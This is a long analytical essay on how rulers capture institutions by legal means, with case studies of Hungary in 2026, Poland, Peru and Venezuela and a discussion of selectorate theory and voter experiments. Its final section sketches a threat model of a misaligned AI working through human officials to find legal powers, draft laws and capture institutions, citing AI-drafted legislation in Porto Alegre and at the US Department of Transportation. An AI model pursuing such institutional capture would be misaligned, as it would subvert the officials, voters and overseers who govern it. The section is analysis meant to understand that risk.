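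An open breach of the law can still divide the people who carry out a ruler's decisions. Venezuela's attorney general did not publicly break with the government while the Tribunal was voiding the Assembly's laws, but she did when it claimed the Assembly's powers for itself.

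## How Hungary's entrenched appointees lost their posts in 2026

When Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026, people chosen by his party, Fidesz, still held the presidency and sat on the Constitutional Court and the Fiscal Council, a body that could block the state budget. A new government needed two thirds of parliament to remove them early or to change many of the laws Fidesz had passed. Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than the two-thirds threshold. By 1 September the president and five constitutional judges had lost their posts.

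### What Fidesz left in place

Fidesz's appointees to the courts had terms of nine or twelve years, long enough to outlast two parliaments. Gizińska (2026) notes in *Amending Hungary’s Constitution to dismantle Fidesz’s grip on power* that the official purpose of these long terms was to keep institutions stable. In 2013 Fidesz also lifted the retirement age for constitutional judges, which let five judges it favoured stay.

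The two-thirds rule for cardinal laws protected policies as well as appointees. The constitution required cardinal laws in about 35 areas, including parts of family policy and taxation.

The Fiscal Council could veto the budget, and the president could dissolve parliament if it had not adopted a budget by the end of March. Fidesz's appointees in these offices could therefore have forced an election on a new government without breaking any rule. The president's post was otherwise mainly ceremonial, but he could delay a law by returning it to parliament or sending it to the Constitutional Court before signing it. Tamás Sulyok, a former president of that court, had held the post since 2024, and his term ran until 2029.

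All these defences could still fall to a single constitutional amendment, and parliament had passed fifteen of those under Fidesz governments since 2011.

### Sulyok's refusal

OSW's *Elections in Hungary* reported that on election night Magyar called on Sulyok to resign once he had asked Magyar to form a government. Sulyok and Péter Polt, the president of the Constitutional Court, refused to resign.

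In June, before the government had published any plan to remove him, Sulyok asked the Constitutional Court whether parliament could end an official's term by amending the constitution. The legal scholar Nóra Chronowski writes in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026) that seven judges asked to withdraw because of a conflict of interest, and that Polt took the case off the agenda. Sulyok also wrote to the Venice Commission, arguing that the government wanted to dismiss him over political disagreements and was avoiding impeachment, which requires proof that a president intentionally broke the law.

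Parliament meanwhile limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting past terms. Orbán had already served twenty, so he could not return to the job.

The government published the draft 17th amendment on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment. Parliament passed it on 13 July by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). Sulyok had five days to sign it, and Magyar told deputies that Sulyok would face impeachment if he did not. Sulyok had called the amendment a clear violation of the constitution, but he signed it. The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reported that he said he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law. The amendment took effect on 19 July,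 and Sulyok's term ended the next day.

### What the 17th amendment changed

| Subject | Under Fidesz | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| President of the republic | Five-year term, held by Sulyok | Sulyok's term ends; his successor serves until a new constitution takes effect, or five years at most |
| Constitutional judges | Twelve-year terms, no age limit | Nine-year terms without re-election, retirement at 70 |
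| President of the Constitutional Court | Parliament chooses | The judges choose |
| Budget and tax laws | The court can review them only on a few grounds | These restrictions end |
| Presidents of the Kúria and the judicial office | Nine-year terms | Six-year terms, with a larger role for judges in nominations |
| Cardinal laws | About 35 areas | Fewer areas; tax policy, public finances and state assets no longer need two thirds |
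| Fiscal Council | Can veto the budget | Has no veto |
| Members of parliament | No term limit | Twelve years in total, counting past service |

The age limit removed Polt, who was 70, and three other constitutional judges, according to Teraz.sk's *Polt skončil na poste predsedu maďarského Ústavného súdu* (2026). A fifth judge, Csaba Hende, had already lost his seat in July because of the amendment. Days after Tisza named Pál Sonnevend, a law professor, as its candidate, parliament elected him to replace Hende. On 15 September it elected five more judges, all Tisza nominees, by 137 votes to 6, as ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* (2026) reported. Sonnevend became the court's president in November.

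Magyar first proposed the chess champion Judit Polgár for president of the republic, but she declined. On 11 August parliament elected András Baka, whom Fidesz had removed as head of the Supreme Court. In his speech Baka said that one party had captured the state under Orbán, but that Hungarians could not build a new country on revenge. Fidesz did not recognise Sulyok's dismissal and boycotted the vote, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Hungarian parliament elects new president after ousting Orban ally* (2026).

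### How a Fidesz rule protected Tisza's amendments

Fidesz challenged the new amendments before the Constitutional Court, where judges it had chosen still held a majority. The court rejected every petition in August. Tímea Drinóczi explains the reasoning in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026). In 2013 Fidesz had limited the court to checking whether parliament followed the right procedure when it amended the constitution. The petitioners argued that a clause ending one person's term was not a constitutional rule. The judges replied that they could not decide this without examining the clause's content, which the 2013 rule forbade.

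Polt dissented. He wanted the court to ask first whether parliament had genuinely used its power to amend the constitution. The court had reasoned similarly against Fidesz in 2012, when it refused to treat the transitional provisions as part of the constitution merely because parliament had labelled them so. Other judges disliked Tisza's measures but voted to reject the petitions. András Patyi, for instance, wrote that he found some of the amendments doubtful as a scholar but had no power to review them as a judge.

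Drinóczi thinks this position was convenient, because the judges could criticise the new majority without having to discuss how its aims differed from those of Fidesz. That may be true, but reviewing the content of Tisza's amendments would have been worse. The court had refused since 2013 to review the content of Fidesz's amendments, so it would have looked partisan if it had started with Tisza's.

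### Telling restoration from capture

The dispute over the amendment was mostly about means. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), published three days after the draft appeared, accepted that the new government had a mandate to reverse Fidesz's stacking of state institutions, but found the plan "reminiscent" of the forced retirements of 2011. The resemblance is real, since Magyar had said he wanted Polt to go and then proposed an age limit Polt had just reached. But the 2011 rule applied to the whole judiciary, while the new one removed four members of one court and restored a limit that Fidesz had lifted.

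Human Rights Watch also objected that the government had avoided using impeachment. This objection is less convincing, because the Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz had chosen, would have conducted it. Magyar mainly faulted Sulyok for letting Orbán's government violate the rule of law, and it would have been hard to prove that this was an intentional breach. Under the existing procedure, Sulyok would probably have stayed in office until 2029.

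The complaint about haste is stronger. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, argued in its opinion *Draft 17th Amendment to the Fundamental Law* (2026) that removing such officials was important enough to require full compliance with the rules on making law. Otherwise, it said, the people responsible for the damage could use procedural arguments to obstruct the repair. It asked the government to extend the consultation to at least 3 July, only six days longer. ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky* reports that Amnesty International also objected, saying the government had skipped the public consultation required by law.

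Others defended the removals. Jaraczewski called them perilous but necessary in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (2026). Baka considered Sulyok's removal justified if it led to a new constitutional order, although he had lost his own post in much the same way.

Chronowski made the fullest case for the measure, arguing that it was exceptional, limited and temporary. She also argued that Sulyok had defended the constitution only when his own job was at stake, pointing out that in 2025 he had signed, without comment, an amendment that allowed a minister to suspend the citizenship of dual nationals and gave the government a constitutional basis for banning Budapest Pride.

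She also denied that the clause was tailor-made against Sulyok, because he could stand for president again and because truly tailor-made laws are worded as if they were general. But being open about the target does not make a law less targeted, and by her standard the age limit that removed Polt would be suspect. Her precedents are also weak. She cites the clauses with which Fidesz ended the terms of Baka and the data protection commissioner, but European courts ruled against Hungary in both cases. In September, Tisza's deputies elected Chronowski to the Constitutional Court.

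If both majorities used the same technique, the difference must be in their purpose. Most of the 17th amendment is restoration, judged by what the next majority will be able to do. A later government will be able to change tax policy with an ordinary majority, and no council will be able to veto its budget. Tisza also gave up some of its own power, since the Constitutional Court can again review its budget and tax laws and the judges now choose the court's president.

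Two parts of the programme do worse. The limit on how long members of parliament can serve will stop 22 of Fidesz's 52 deputies from standing again, as Gizińska reports, but it hardly affects a new party like Tisza. Tisza also chose all six new constitutional judges alone. Amnesty complained that one party had decided on Sonnevend without consulting anyone, just as under Orbán, according to ČT24's *Maďarský parlament schválil nového ústavního soudce. Jako za Orbána, zní kritika*. Tisza could have sought its rivals' agreement, as the rules before 2010 had required. Even if Fidesz had refused, Tisza would have shown that it wanted judges acceptable to more than one party.

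Critics also warned that any future two-thirds majority could now end the term of any official it disliked. Fidesz set that precedent in 2011, but Tisza has made it easier to follow by using it too after promising to restore the rule of law.

The new constitution and electoral law, which Magyar has promised by 2030, will be a better test of Tisza's intentions. According to *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, Magyar announced on 2 December that the government would soon publish a bill on how to draft the constitution and invite comments from everyone. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, points out that Tisza's shares of votes and seats were almost the same as those of Fidesz in 2022. The next party to win by such a margin could therefore rewrite the constitution alone again. Consulting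 the public carries little risk for Tisza. Giving up the electoral bonus would be much stronger evidence of restoration, because Tisza could lose its own supermajority as a result.

European institutions had not settled the matter by late November either. The European Commission praised the changes to the judiciary but still criticised how the state distributed its advertising. Groups in the European Parliament disagreed about whether to end the sanctions procedure the Parliament had started against Hungary in 2018. The Venice Commission had replaced its urgent review of Sulyok's removal with an ordinary one, and its delegation heard Fidesz's objections in Budapest on 29 October.

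### Poland and the two-thirds threshold

In Poland, a new majority was too small to override the president's veto. Donald Tusk's coalition defeated the nationalist Law and Justice party in 2023, winning 248 of the 460 seats in the lower house. An override takes three fifths of the votes, or 276 if everyone votes. President Andrzej Duda was an ally of the defeated party, and so was Karol Nawrocki, who succeeded him in 2025. A Bloomberg report on Investor.bg says that the president kept Tusk from making key changes, and that Magyar was determined to avoid this.

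Law and Justice had never held the two-thirds majority needed to rewrite Poland's constitution, so it had fewer legal defences than Fidesz. Those defences still lasted longer, because Tusk had a smaller majority than Hungary's new government and faced a president with a real veto. Poland's president could also claim a mandate of his own, because voters elect him directly. Hungary's president, Sulyok, owed his post to a parliamentary majority that no longer existed, and about 70 percent of Hungarian respondents supported his removal.

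Without its electoral bonus, Tisza would have been in much the same position as Tusk. Sulyok and Polt could have stayed, and the Fiscal Council could have vetoed the budget. Fidesz's rules would have protected its appointees from any majority of 100 to 132 seats, but not from one of 133 or more. Fidesz could have made a rival majority that large much less likely by adopting proportional elections, but then it would probably have lost its own power to amend the constitution alone.

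Two thirds of the seats is not always enough to remove entrenched appointees. It was not enough for Venezuela's opposition after the 2015 election, because the government had already captured the Supreme Tribunal. In Hungary, Orbán conceded defeat, Sulyok signed the amendment and the Constitutional Court let it stand. They may have acted out of respect for the law, or because Tisza had won so clearly that resistance looked hopeless. We cannot tell from a single landslide which explanation is right, or whether they would have given way to a majority of one seat.

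The amendment also left in place some of what Fidesz had built. Tisza could end a judge's term with one vote, but Orbán's allies had merged their media into a foundation in 2018, and it still controlled hundreds of outlets in November 2026.

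## Whose support legal capture needed

Orbán left office after losing one election. Maduro's party lost the 2015 legislative election, but he stayed in power for another ten years, until US forces seized him in January 2026. Most voters had turned against him long before then, so he must have been relying on the support of other people.

Rulers who captured institutions by legal means needed support from five main groups. Voters put Orbán, Chávez and Fujimori in office and gave them the seats and referendum victories they used to change the rules. Legislators passed the amendments and filled the protected posts. Appointees such as judges and election officials made the decisions a leader needed, sometimes long after the majority that chose them had gone. Business allies supplied money and friendly news coverage in return for contracts and licences. The armed forces and police could arrest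 a ruler's opponents, but they could also remove the ruler, so he needed their obedience even if he never sent them into the streets.

### The winning coalition

Selectorate theory, a political science account of how leaders stay in office, distinguishes the supporters a ruler needs from those who are merely useful. The "selectorate" is everyone who has an institutional say in choosing leaders. The "winning coalition" is the part of the selectorate that Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, define as the minimal set of people whose support the incumbent needs to remain in power. In a presidential democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is roughly half of those who vote. In a military dictatorship, the selectorate might be the officer corps and the winning coalition a few generals.

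A ruler can cheaply reward ten people with bribes and contracts but can't bribe half an electorate, so a leader who needs a large coalition has to put more effort into policies that benefit everyone. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson add that leaders in large-coalition systems, most of which are democracies, find it harder to stay in office. An elected leader therefore has a reason to make his coalition smaller.

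A supporter's price also depends on how easy he is to replace. Suppose a ruler has 100 units of money and needs ten supporters. A rival would also need ten, and would divide the same 100 units equally among them. If the rival could choose from 1,000 people, a supporter who defected would have a 1 in 100 chance of receiving 10 units, so defecting would be worth 0.1 units on average. The ruler could keep all ten supporters for little more than 1 unit in total. If the rival could choose from only 20 people, the chance would be one half, defecting would be worth 5 units, and the ruler would have to pay 50 in total. The full theory is more complicated, because a rival may promise a place to whoever helps him first. But the example fits Montesinos's payments, which were low for legislators he could replace and high for television owners, who were irreplaceable.

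In terms of selectorate theory, legal capture shrinks the winning coalition but leaves the selectorate unchanged. Venezuelans could still vote in 2024, but the government had already captured the electoral council and the Supreme Tribunal, so to stay in power it needed the support of a much smaller group of judges, officials and officers.

The theory is harder to apply to such a regime than to a democracy. *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, a critical review, doubts that the theory's two main concepts are useful in autocracies where formal institutions for changing leaders are missing or don't matter. No Venezuelan law lists the officers whose refusal would bring down a president. It is also easy to argue in a circle by deciding after a ruler falls that whoever deserted him must have been essential. A fairer test is to find cases where one group withdrew its support and see whether the ruler survived.

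### Graham and Svolik's experiment

Elections protect democracy only if some of a leader's own supporters will vote against him for damaging it. In surveys, more than 85 percent of Americans agree that democracy is better than any other form of government. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America*, tested whether people would act on this belief when it meant giving up something else they wanted.

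In August and September 2018, researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 1,691 Americans to each make 16 choices between two imaginary candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates' party, policies, age, profession and other traits. In seven of the choices, one candidate also held an undemocratic position and the other a neutral one, such as having served on a scheduling committee. The undemocratic positions resembled real American practices, and some were lawful. One candidate might support a redistricting plan that gave his party two extra seats, and another might say the governor should ignore rulings by judges the other party had appointed.

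Graham and Svolik found that an undemocratic position reduced a candidate's average share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 percent. To measure party loyalty, they looked at contests between a Democrat and a Republican. When both candidates held neutral positions, 63.1 percent of respondents chose their own party's candidate. That share fell to 54.8 percent when their party's candidate held an undemocratic position, a loss of about 13 percent of the candidate's supporters.

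Random assignment also produced some unlikely candidates, such as Republicans to the left of their Democratic opponents. When Graham and Svolik kept only contests that resembled real ones, the undemocratic candidate lost just 3.5 points of vote share among all voters. They describe this as 3.5 percent of voters realistically punishing violations, but it does not measure how many of a candidate's own supporters deserted him. The estimate is also very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.6 to 9.5, so the true penalty could be zero or close to the 11.7 points in the full experiment.

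A simple model explains why the penalty shrinks when parties are far apart. In it, a voter's dislike of a candidate is *a* times the square of the distance between their policy positions, plus *d* if the candidate is undemocratic. Suppose the candidates stand at −0.2 and 0.2 on a left-right scale, *a* is 8 and *d* is 2. If both respect democracy, voters to the right of 0 prefer the right-wing candidate. If he then turns undemocratic, the dividing line moves right by *d* / (2 × *a* × the gap between the candidates), which is 2 / (2 × 8 × 0.4), or about 0.31. He loses the voters between 0 and 0.31 and keeps everyone further right. If the candidates stood at −0.4 and 0.4 instead, the line would move only half as far.

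In the experiment, a candidate who wanted to prosecute journalists lost 16.1 points, while one who wanted the governor to rule by executive order lost 10.5. Voters punished tax cheating and extramarital affairs more severely than offences against democracy. If voters elsewhere react similarly, a leader risks less by expanding his decree powers than by openly attacking the press.

Graham and Svolik checked their results against a real election. The night before Montana's special election for the US House of Representatives in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most absentee voters had already sent in their ballots, so the researchers could compare them with people who voted the next day. They estimated that the assault reduced Gianforte's share of the election-day vote by 3.6 points, mostly in politically moderate precincts. He still won by six points.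 However, assaulting a reporter is different from planning to weaken institutions, and voters may have disliked the violence more than any threat to the press.

### Later experiments and other countries

Later experiments have repeatedly found that few people will vote for the opposing party to punish their own. In some, people who learned that their party had cheated felt less attached to it but still voted for it. The total penalty for undemocratic candidates rose from 11 to 17.9 percent when respondents could vote in several races on the same ballot, perhaps because they could punish one candidate and still support their party in other races.

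A related experiment tested whether voters in the United States, the United Kingdom, the Czech Republic, Mexico and South Korea tolerate undemocratic behaviour from competent politicians. Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser re-analysed its data in several ways and found the results robust. Re-analysis cannot settle the more basic objection that respondents give up nothing when they choose between imaginary candidates.

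In Poland, people who cared less about liberal democratic norms punished candidates less for violating them, according to PoliSciData's summary of another candidate experiment. PsyPost's *Why do voters support candidates who undermine democracy* reports a study that found that such voters mostly did not mind undemocratic candidates, with little sign that they actively preferred them. A leader who backslides can therefore win their votes with policies, without persuading them that courts are harmful.

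Svolik said in *Study finds Americans prize party loyalty over democratic principles* (2020), a Yale press release, that if so few Americans punish undemocratic behaviour, nobody should be surprised that voters failed to stop aspiring autocrats in Turkey, Hungary or Venezuela. But Americans who desert their party usually have only one realistic alternative, and it is far from their own views. The model predicts more desertion when the alternative is closer, and Hungarians had a closer alternative in 2026, when a former Fidesz insider led the opposition.

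### Peru's unpopular Congress

Loyal voters let leaders get away with a good deal, but leaders may not need them. Peru's 2021–2026 Congress had less than 5 percent approval, according to *El legado del Congreso saliente* (Bianchi, 2026). It also had no dominant party. In 2021 the Marxist party Perú Libre won 37 of the 130 seats, and the right-wing Fuerza Popular, led by Alberto Fujimori's daughter Keiko, won 24. The first legislator changed sides 44 days after members received their credentials, and others were still leaving their parties weeks before the term ended.

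This Congress nevertheless took control of the main institutions that could check it. Electing a member of the Constitutional Tribunal requires a two-thirds majority in Congress (87 votes), which Alberto Fujimori's party lacked in the 1990s. In May 2022, parties from the left and right voted together to elect six of the seven members at once. The two-thirds rule is meant to make rival parties agree on independent judges, but in Peru they could also agree on judges who suited all of them.

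The other institutions followed, each making the next easier to capture. In 2023 the new Tribunal sided with Congress in a dispute over whether ordinary courts could block its decisions, including its choice of a new ombudsman. Congress then gave the post to Josué Gutiérrez, a former lawyer for Perú Libre's founder, with Fuerza Popular's support. The ombudsman defends citizens' rights against the state and also chairs the committee that selects the National Board of Justice, which appoints and disciplines judges and prosecutors.

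In March 2024 Congress barred two members of that board from public office for ten years, after a dispute about whether one of them could serve past the age of 75. A new board took over in January 2025, and that September it suspended the attorney general, Delia Espinoza. Tomás Gálvez became acting head of the prosecution service. An earlier board had dismissed him, but the Constitutional Tribunal had reinstated him. By July 2026 he had reorganised the anti-corruption prosecutors' offices and moved Rafael Vela, who had coordinated the team investigating Keiko Fujimori.

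Congress can bar senior officials, including Supreme Court judges, from office for up to ten years for breaking the constitution, and it has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a breach. The board can dismiss other judges for misconduct, and every judge needs its reconfirmation every seven years. A judge who rules against powerful legislators therefore risks his career even if nobody has threatened him. Bianchi (2026), in *El inicio del gobierno de Keiko Fujimori*, reports that judges and prosecutors complained of harassment.

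### What held the parties together

Perú Libre and Fuerza Popular disagreed about the economy and much else, but many of their members feared prosecutors. Scandals over legislators who took part of their employees' wages involved several parties, and all of these parties could gain from weaker investigators. Bianchi describes Peru's Congress as a network of opportunistic coalitions that changed laws to secure impunity and stay in power.

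Some party leaders also had businesses to protect. The founders of two parties owned private universities, and the universities regulator had refused to license one of the universities. In 2022 Congress changed the regulator's board to give universities more influence over it. Even a legislator who wanted only this reform had reason to help colleagues who wanted a friendlier prosecutor, because he would need their votes later.

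Legislators also wanted to keep their seats. In a 2018 referendum, Peruvians voted overwhelmingly to ban the immediate re-election of members of Congress and refused to bring back a second chamber. In March 2024 Congress amended the constitution to allow re-election and restore the second chamber anyway. Such an alliance can survive very low approval ratings because its members trade with one another and need nothing from the public until the next election.

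Peru's Congress did need the security forces. On 7 December 2022, President Pedro Castillo announced that he was dissolving Congress, which was about to try to remove him. Fujimori had done the same in 1992 with the army's backing, but this time the armed forces and police refused. Congress removed Castillo within hours, and police arrested him. He was unpopular, but less so than Congress. Soldiers and police then put down protests against his successor, Dina Boluarte, and about fifty people died. No one has shown that Congress bribed the generals. Castillo had no legal power to dissolve Congress that day, so the generals could abandon him just by obeying the constitution.

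Boluarte had no party of her own in Congress and depended on the same alliance. It protected her for almost three years, then withdrew its support in October 2025, six months before a general election. Public anger about crime had grown, and legislators who could now run again probably wanted to distance themselves from her.

### Keiko Fujimori's victory

Keiko Fujimori narrowly won the presidential run-off in June 2026, after losing those of 2011, 2016 and 2021, and took office on 28 July. Bianchi notes that she called the country's situation "catastrophic", despite her party's role in the outgoing Congress.

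Voters elected Fujimori, the leader of one of the strongest parties in Congress, even though only 5 percent of them approved of Congress. Her party, Fuerza Popular, had more support than that, because people who liked it could still dislike a chamber full of its rivals. In the run-off she also had to beat only one opponent, whom many voters liked even less. And because so many parties and presidents had shared power since 2021, voters could not easily decide whom to blame. In Hungary in 2026 that was easy, since Fidesz had governed for sixteen years without needing any other party's votes.

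The alliance could choose judges and remove presidents without public approval, but Fujimori still needed about half the valid votes to become president, and a small shift would have given the office to her opponent. Her victory put an elected president at the head of the alliance for the first time. Her party's Miguel Torres also became president of the restored Senate. Bianchi reports specialists' warnings about concentrated power. But the judges and board members already in place owed their posts to several parties, and it was too early to know whether they would serve hers alone.

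### Venezuela's armed forces

Venezuela's government lost control of the National Assembly in 2015. It could not make up for the lost voter support through a pact with other parties, because its opponents held two thirds of the seats. The Supreme Tribunal annulled the Assembly's decisions, but the government relied on the armed forces to disperse crowds, which judges could not do.

Officers received a great deal in return. Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez destituye a Vladimir Padrino López como ministro de Defensa* lists mining, oil and food distribution companies, customs, and important ministries under military control, amid many accusations of corruption. Goods were scarce and the state rationed foreign currency, so a general who controlled imports could grow rich without taking bribes. The armed forces thus took over part of the role that friendly businesspeople played in Hungary.

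Vladimir Padrino, the defence minister from October 2014, did more than anyone to secure what officers called their "absolute loyalty" to Maduro, according to El Economista's *Delcy Rodríguez destituye al ministro de Defensa* (2026). He had strong personal reasons to do so, since US prosecutors had accused him of conspiring to traffic drugs and Washington offered up to $15 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Officers in that position could lose their freedom as well as their income if the government fell. Fear of prosecution kept Venezuelan generals loyal to Maduro, much as it kept Peruvian legislators loyal to one another.

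The opposition tested this loyalty in 2019. Juan Guaidó, the president of the National Assembly, declared himself interim president that January, and more than fifty governments recognised him. On 30 April he appeared outside a Caracas air base with a small group of soldiers and called on the rest of the military to join him. The head of the intelligence service defected, but the high command did not, and the uprising failed within a day. Maduro stayed in power even though Guaidó had the support of an elected legislature, large crowds and foreign governments.

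Maduro also found a substitute for the elected legislature. In 2017 his government held an election for a constituent assembly, and the opposition boycotted the vote. La diaria's *Delcy Rodríguez dijo que “habrá elecciones” en Venezuela* (2026) reports that the assembly never produced a constitution but took powers that let it replace the legislature. Delcy Rodríguez was the assembly's first president.

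### After US forces seized Maduro

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Maduro in a raid on Fuerte Tiuna, the main military complex in Caracas. The Supreme Tribunal ordered Rodríguez, by then his vice-president, to take over as acting president.

The order, reproduced in NTN24's *Tribunal que avaló la "reelección" de Maduro declara a Delcy Rodríguez presidenta* (2026), is a good example of what a captured court can supply. The Constitutional Chamber acted on its own initiative. It admitted that the constitution did not literally provide for the situation, and relied on its position as the constitution's final interpreter. It described Maduro's absence as a temporary inability to do his job, whereas a permanent vacancy so early in his term would have required a new election. A vice-president may stand in for an absent president for 90 days, which the Assembly can extend by another 90, but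 Rodríguez was still acting president eleven months later.

After foreign troops removed Maduro, the judges and generals who had kept him in power transferred their support to his deputy, which showed that he was replaceable. The armed forces declared their full support for her, and US President Donald Trump accepted her too.

Rodríguez at first left the high command almost untouched, according to La Gaceta's *Venezuela*. Within days she put General Gustavo González López, a former intelligence chief, in charge of the presidential guard and military counterintelligence. On 18 March she dismissed Padrino and made González defence minister. In July she replaced the armed forces' operational commander, according to El Carabobeño's *Delcy Rodríguez cambió al jefe operativo de la FANB* (2026), and eju.tv's *La purga silenciosa en la Fuerza Armada de Venezuela* (2026) put the number of generals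 and admirals she had retired at 110. By mid-August, only one of the 29 regional defence commanders still held his pre-raid post, according to Barráez's *Delcy Rodríguez reconfiguró casi todo el mando militar territorial en Venezuela* (2026).

Selectorate theory helps explain how she could do this. There were many ambitious officers and few top commands, so each commander was easy to replace even though the armed forces as a whole were not. The order of her moves also mattered, because the officers she was about to dismiss might have acted together, and by March a man she had chosen was already watching them. US pressure may have helped as well, since Washington wanted some of the same men gone.

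### The promised elections

Rodríguez has repeatedly promised elections, but The Rio Times' *Venezuela Still Has No Election Date* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that no date had been set. In a televised address on 29 October, she said a renewed electoral authority would organise them once several conditions were met, including legal reform and guarantees for all political forces. MercoPress' *Soy la persona adecuada* (2026) reports that she also argued that only someone who knew the Venezuelan state from the inside could lead the change.

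On 26 October, a US official described the sequence Washington prefers. The Supreme Tribunal would get new members by the end of the year, and the National Electoral Council soon afterwards. Rodríguez would then declare the presidency vacant, which would open a six-month period for calling an election. The government and parts of the opposition have been negotiating since August over a plan that puts regional elections before the presidential one. María Corina Machado, who returned to Venezuela on 25 October after almost ten months abroad, rejects holding the regional elections first and wants a presidential election in 2027.

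Renewing the court and the council first makes sense, because in 2024 those two bodies declared the losing candidate the winner. But starting with them also gives Rodríguez several chances to delay. The National Assembly elects the justices, and the governing party has dominated it since the December 2020 election, which most of the opposition boycotted. The Rio Times found no statement from either government about what would happen if the court missed its deadline. Rodríguez still has reasons to keep her promise, since the United States has already removed one Venezuelan president by force and has an oil agreement with her government.

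### Which groups a ruler could replace

| Group | Who managed without it | What took its place |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Maduro after 2015; Peru's Congress between elections | Armed forces and judges; a pact among parties |
| Legislators | Maduro from 2016 to 2020 | The Supreme Tribunal and a constituent assembly |
| Business allies | Chávez, for the most part | Oil revenue and state companies |
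| Appointees | Nobody | |
| Armed forces and police | Nobody | |

The table includes Chávez because much of Venezuelan business supported a strike against him in 2002 and 2003. He outlasted it and gained firm control of the state oil company, whose income then paid for his social programmes.

Every case involved appointees, because someone had to turn the leader's wishes into decisions that other officials would accept as valid. Every case also involved security forces, but rulers needed very different things from them. Orbán needed soldiers and police only to keep doing their ordinary jobs, while Maduro needed them to arrest thousands of people. Chávez's hold on office depended on them in April 2002, when some officers removed him and others brought him back two days later.

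Whether legal capture needs voters' support is less clear than the table suggests. Maduro and the Peruvian legislators managed without popular support only after an election had given them or their predecessors the power to fill posts. Chávez had won the votes that let his movement pack the Supreme Tribunal in 2004. Maduro inherited a friendly court, and his allies in the legislature later refilled it with new justices. In January 2026 that court made Rodríguez acting president, although voters had not elected her to that office.

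## What an AI could do through human officials

A misaligned AI would also need appointees and security forces wherever people still run the institutions. It has no seat in parliament and can't sign a decree, so it would have to get officials to act for it. Montesinos held no elected office either, but he directed judges and legislators for years.

To capture an institution by legal means, someone has to find a suitable legal power, draft the law that uses it, choose appointees who will comply, persuade legislators and the public, and pay or threaten people who hold out. Someone also has to hold the office that issues the orders. Officials already use AI for parts of this work, mostly for ordinary purposes. In none of the cases below did an AI capture a public institution.

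### Finding a usable legal power

Some of the steps that helped leaders most began with an unexpected reading of existing law. Fujimori's legislative majority passed an ordinary statute that interpreted a constitutional term limit so that he could run again. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal cited a deadlock in the legislature as grounds for choosing the electoral council itself. An AI that can read a country's whole legal code might find more such readings than a team of lawyers could.

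The nearest evidence is about arguing points of law. Lawfare reports that the lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave a language model questions that US Supreme Court justices had asked at a hearing, and got sophisticated answers much like his own. Lawfare's writers repeated the experiment with TikTok's appeals-court case against the US government and were similarly impressed. But in both cases the judges had already picked out the issues, whereas a system looking for a way around a term limit would have to find the issue itself.

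An AI would also have to rely on legal powers that exist. An invented power would be of little use for capturing an institution, because opponents could look up the law. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) gave language models real bills from the Romanian Senate and compared their reasoning with the official explanatory memoranda. Invented content was a greater risk than consistent political bias, and that risk depended on the task and on how well the training data covered the subject.

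Finding a legal opening was often easier than using it. Any Hungarian lawyer could have read the rule on amending the constitution, but only Orbán had enough seats in parliament to use it. An AI that found a clever legal argument would still need a court or ministry to accept it.

### Porto Alegre's water meters

AI has written law. In June 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the municipal water department from charging owners to replace stolen water meters. His request was 289 characters long, according to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024). It specified that the bill should originate in the legislature, not the executive, so Rosário had dealt with that legal question himself. ChatGPT returned eight articles and a statement of reasons.

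Rosário's office entered ChatGPT's text in the council's electronic system unchanged. The council's drafting staff noticed that the statement of reasons was unfinished, because the model had reached its length limit, and the office sent a complete one that ChatGPT had also written. The staff then turned the bill into an amendment to a 1987 law and deleted an article that let the water department issue supplementary rules. They kept most of the rest, with changes in wording, and did not change the new statement of reasons. A file from Porto Alegre City Council shows the original text beside the staff's version.

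ChatGPT had added one of the provisions they kept. If the department took more than 30 days to replace a meter, it could not charge for water for the period without one. Rosário had not asked for this, but he thought it was a good idea. The council passed the bill unanimously, and the mayor signed it.

Rosário revealed only then who had written the bill. He told the Associated Press that it "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote" if he had said so earlier. The council's president called it a "dangerous precedent".

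The drafting staff caught the faults they would look for in any bill, and nothing in the file suggests they suspected that a machine had written this one. The article they deleted handed rule-making to an executive agency. Such a clause matters little in a law on water meters, but in a law on courts or elections it could give a government a good deal of discretion.

Porto Alegre's councillors made a provision law without knowing that an AI had thought of it. This is a precedent, but a limited one, because the sponsor had read the provision and agreed with it, and nobody had much reason to object to cheaper water meters. If a clause had weakened a court, opponents would have been looking for it. The model was GPT-3.5, far weaker than the models of 2026, so the bill's faults are weak evidence of what a current system would get wrong.

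### Federal rules and court orders

National governments have since become interested in drafting with AI. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini, and had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues "We want good enough," and wanted to go in 30 days from an idea to a draft ready for the government's regulatory office to review.

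More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before. One recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing a regulation. Another noticed that the document Gemini produced seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself. The presenter was not very worried about errors because they expected staff to catch them. One employee concluded that the job would become proofreading.

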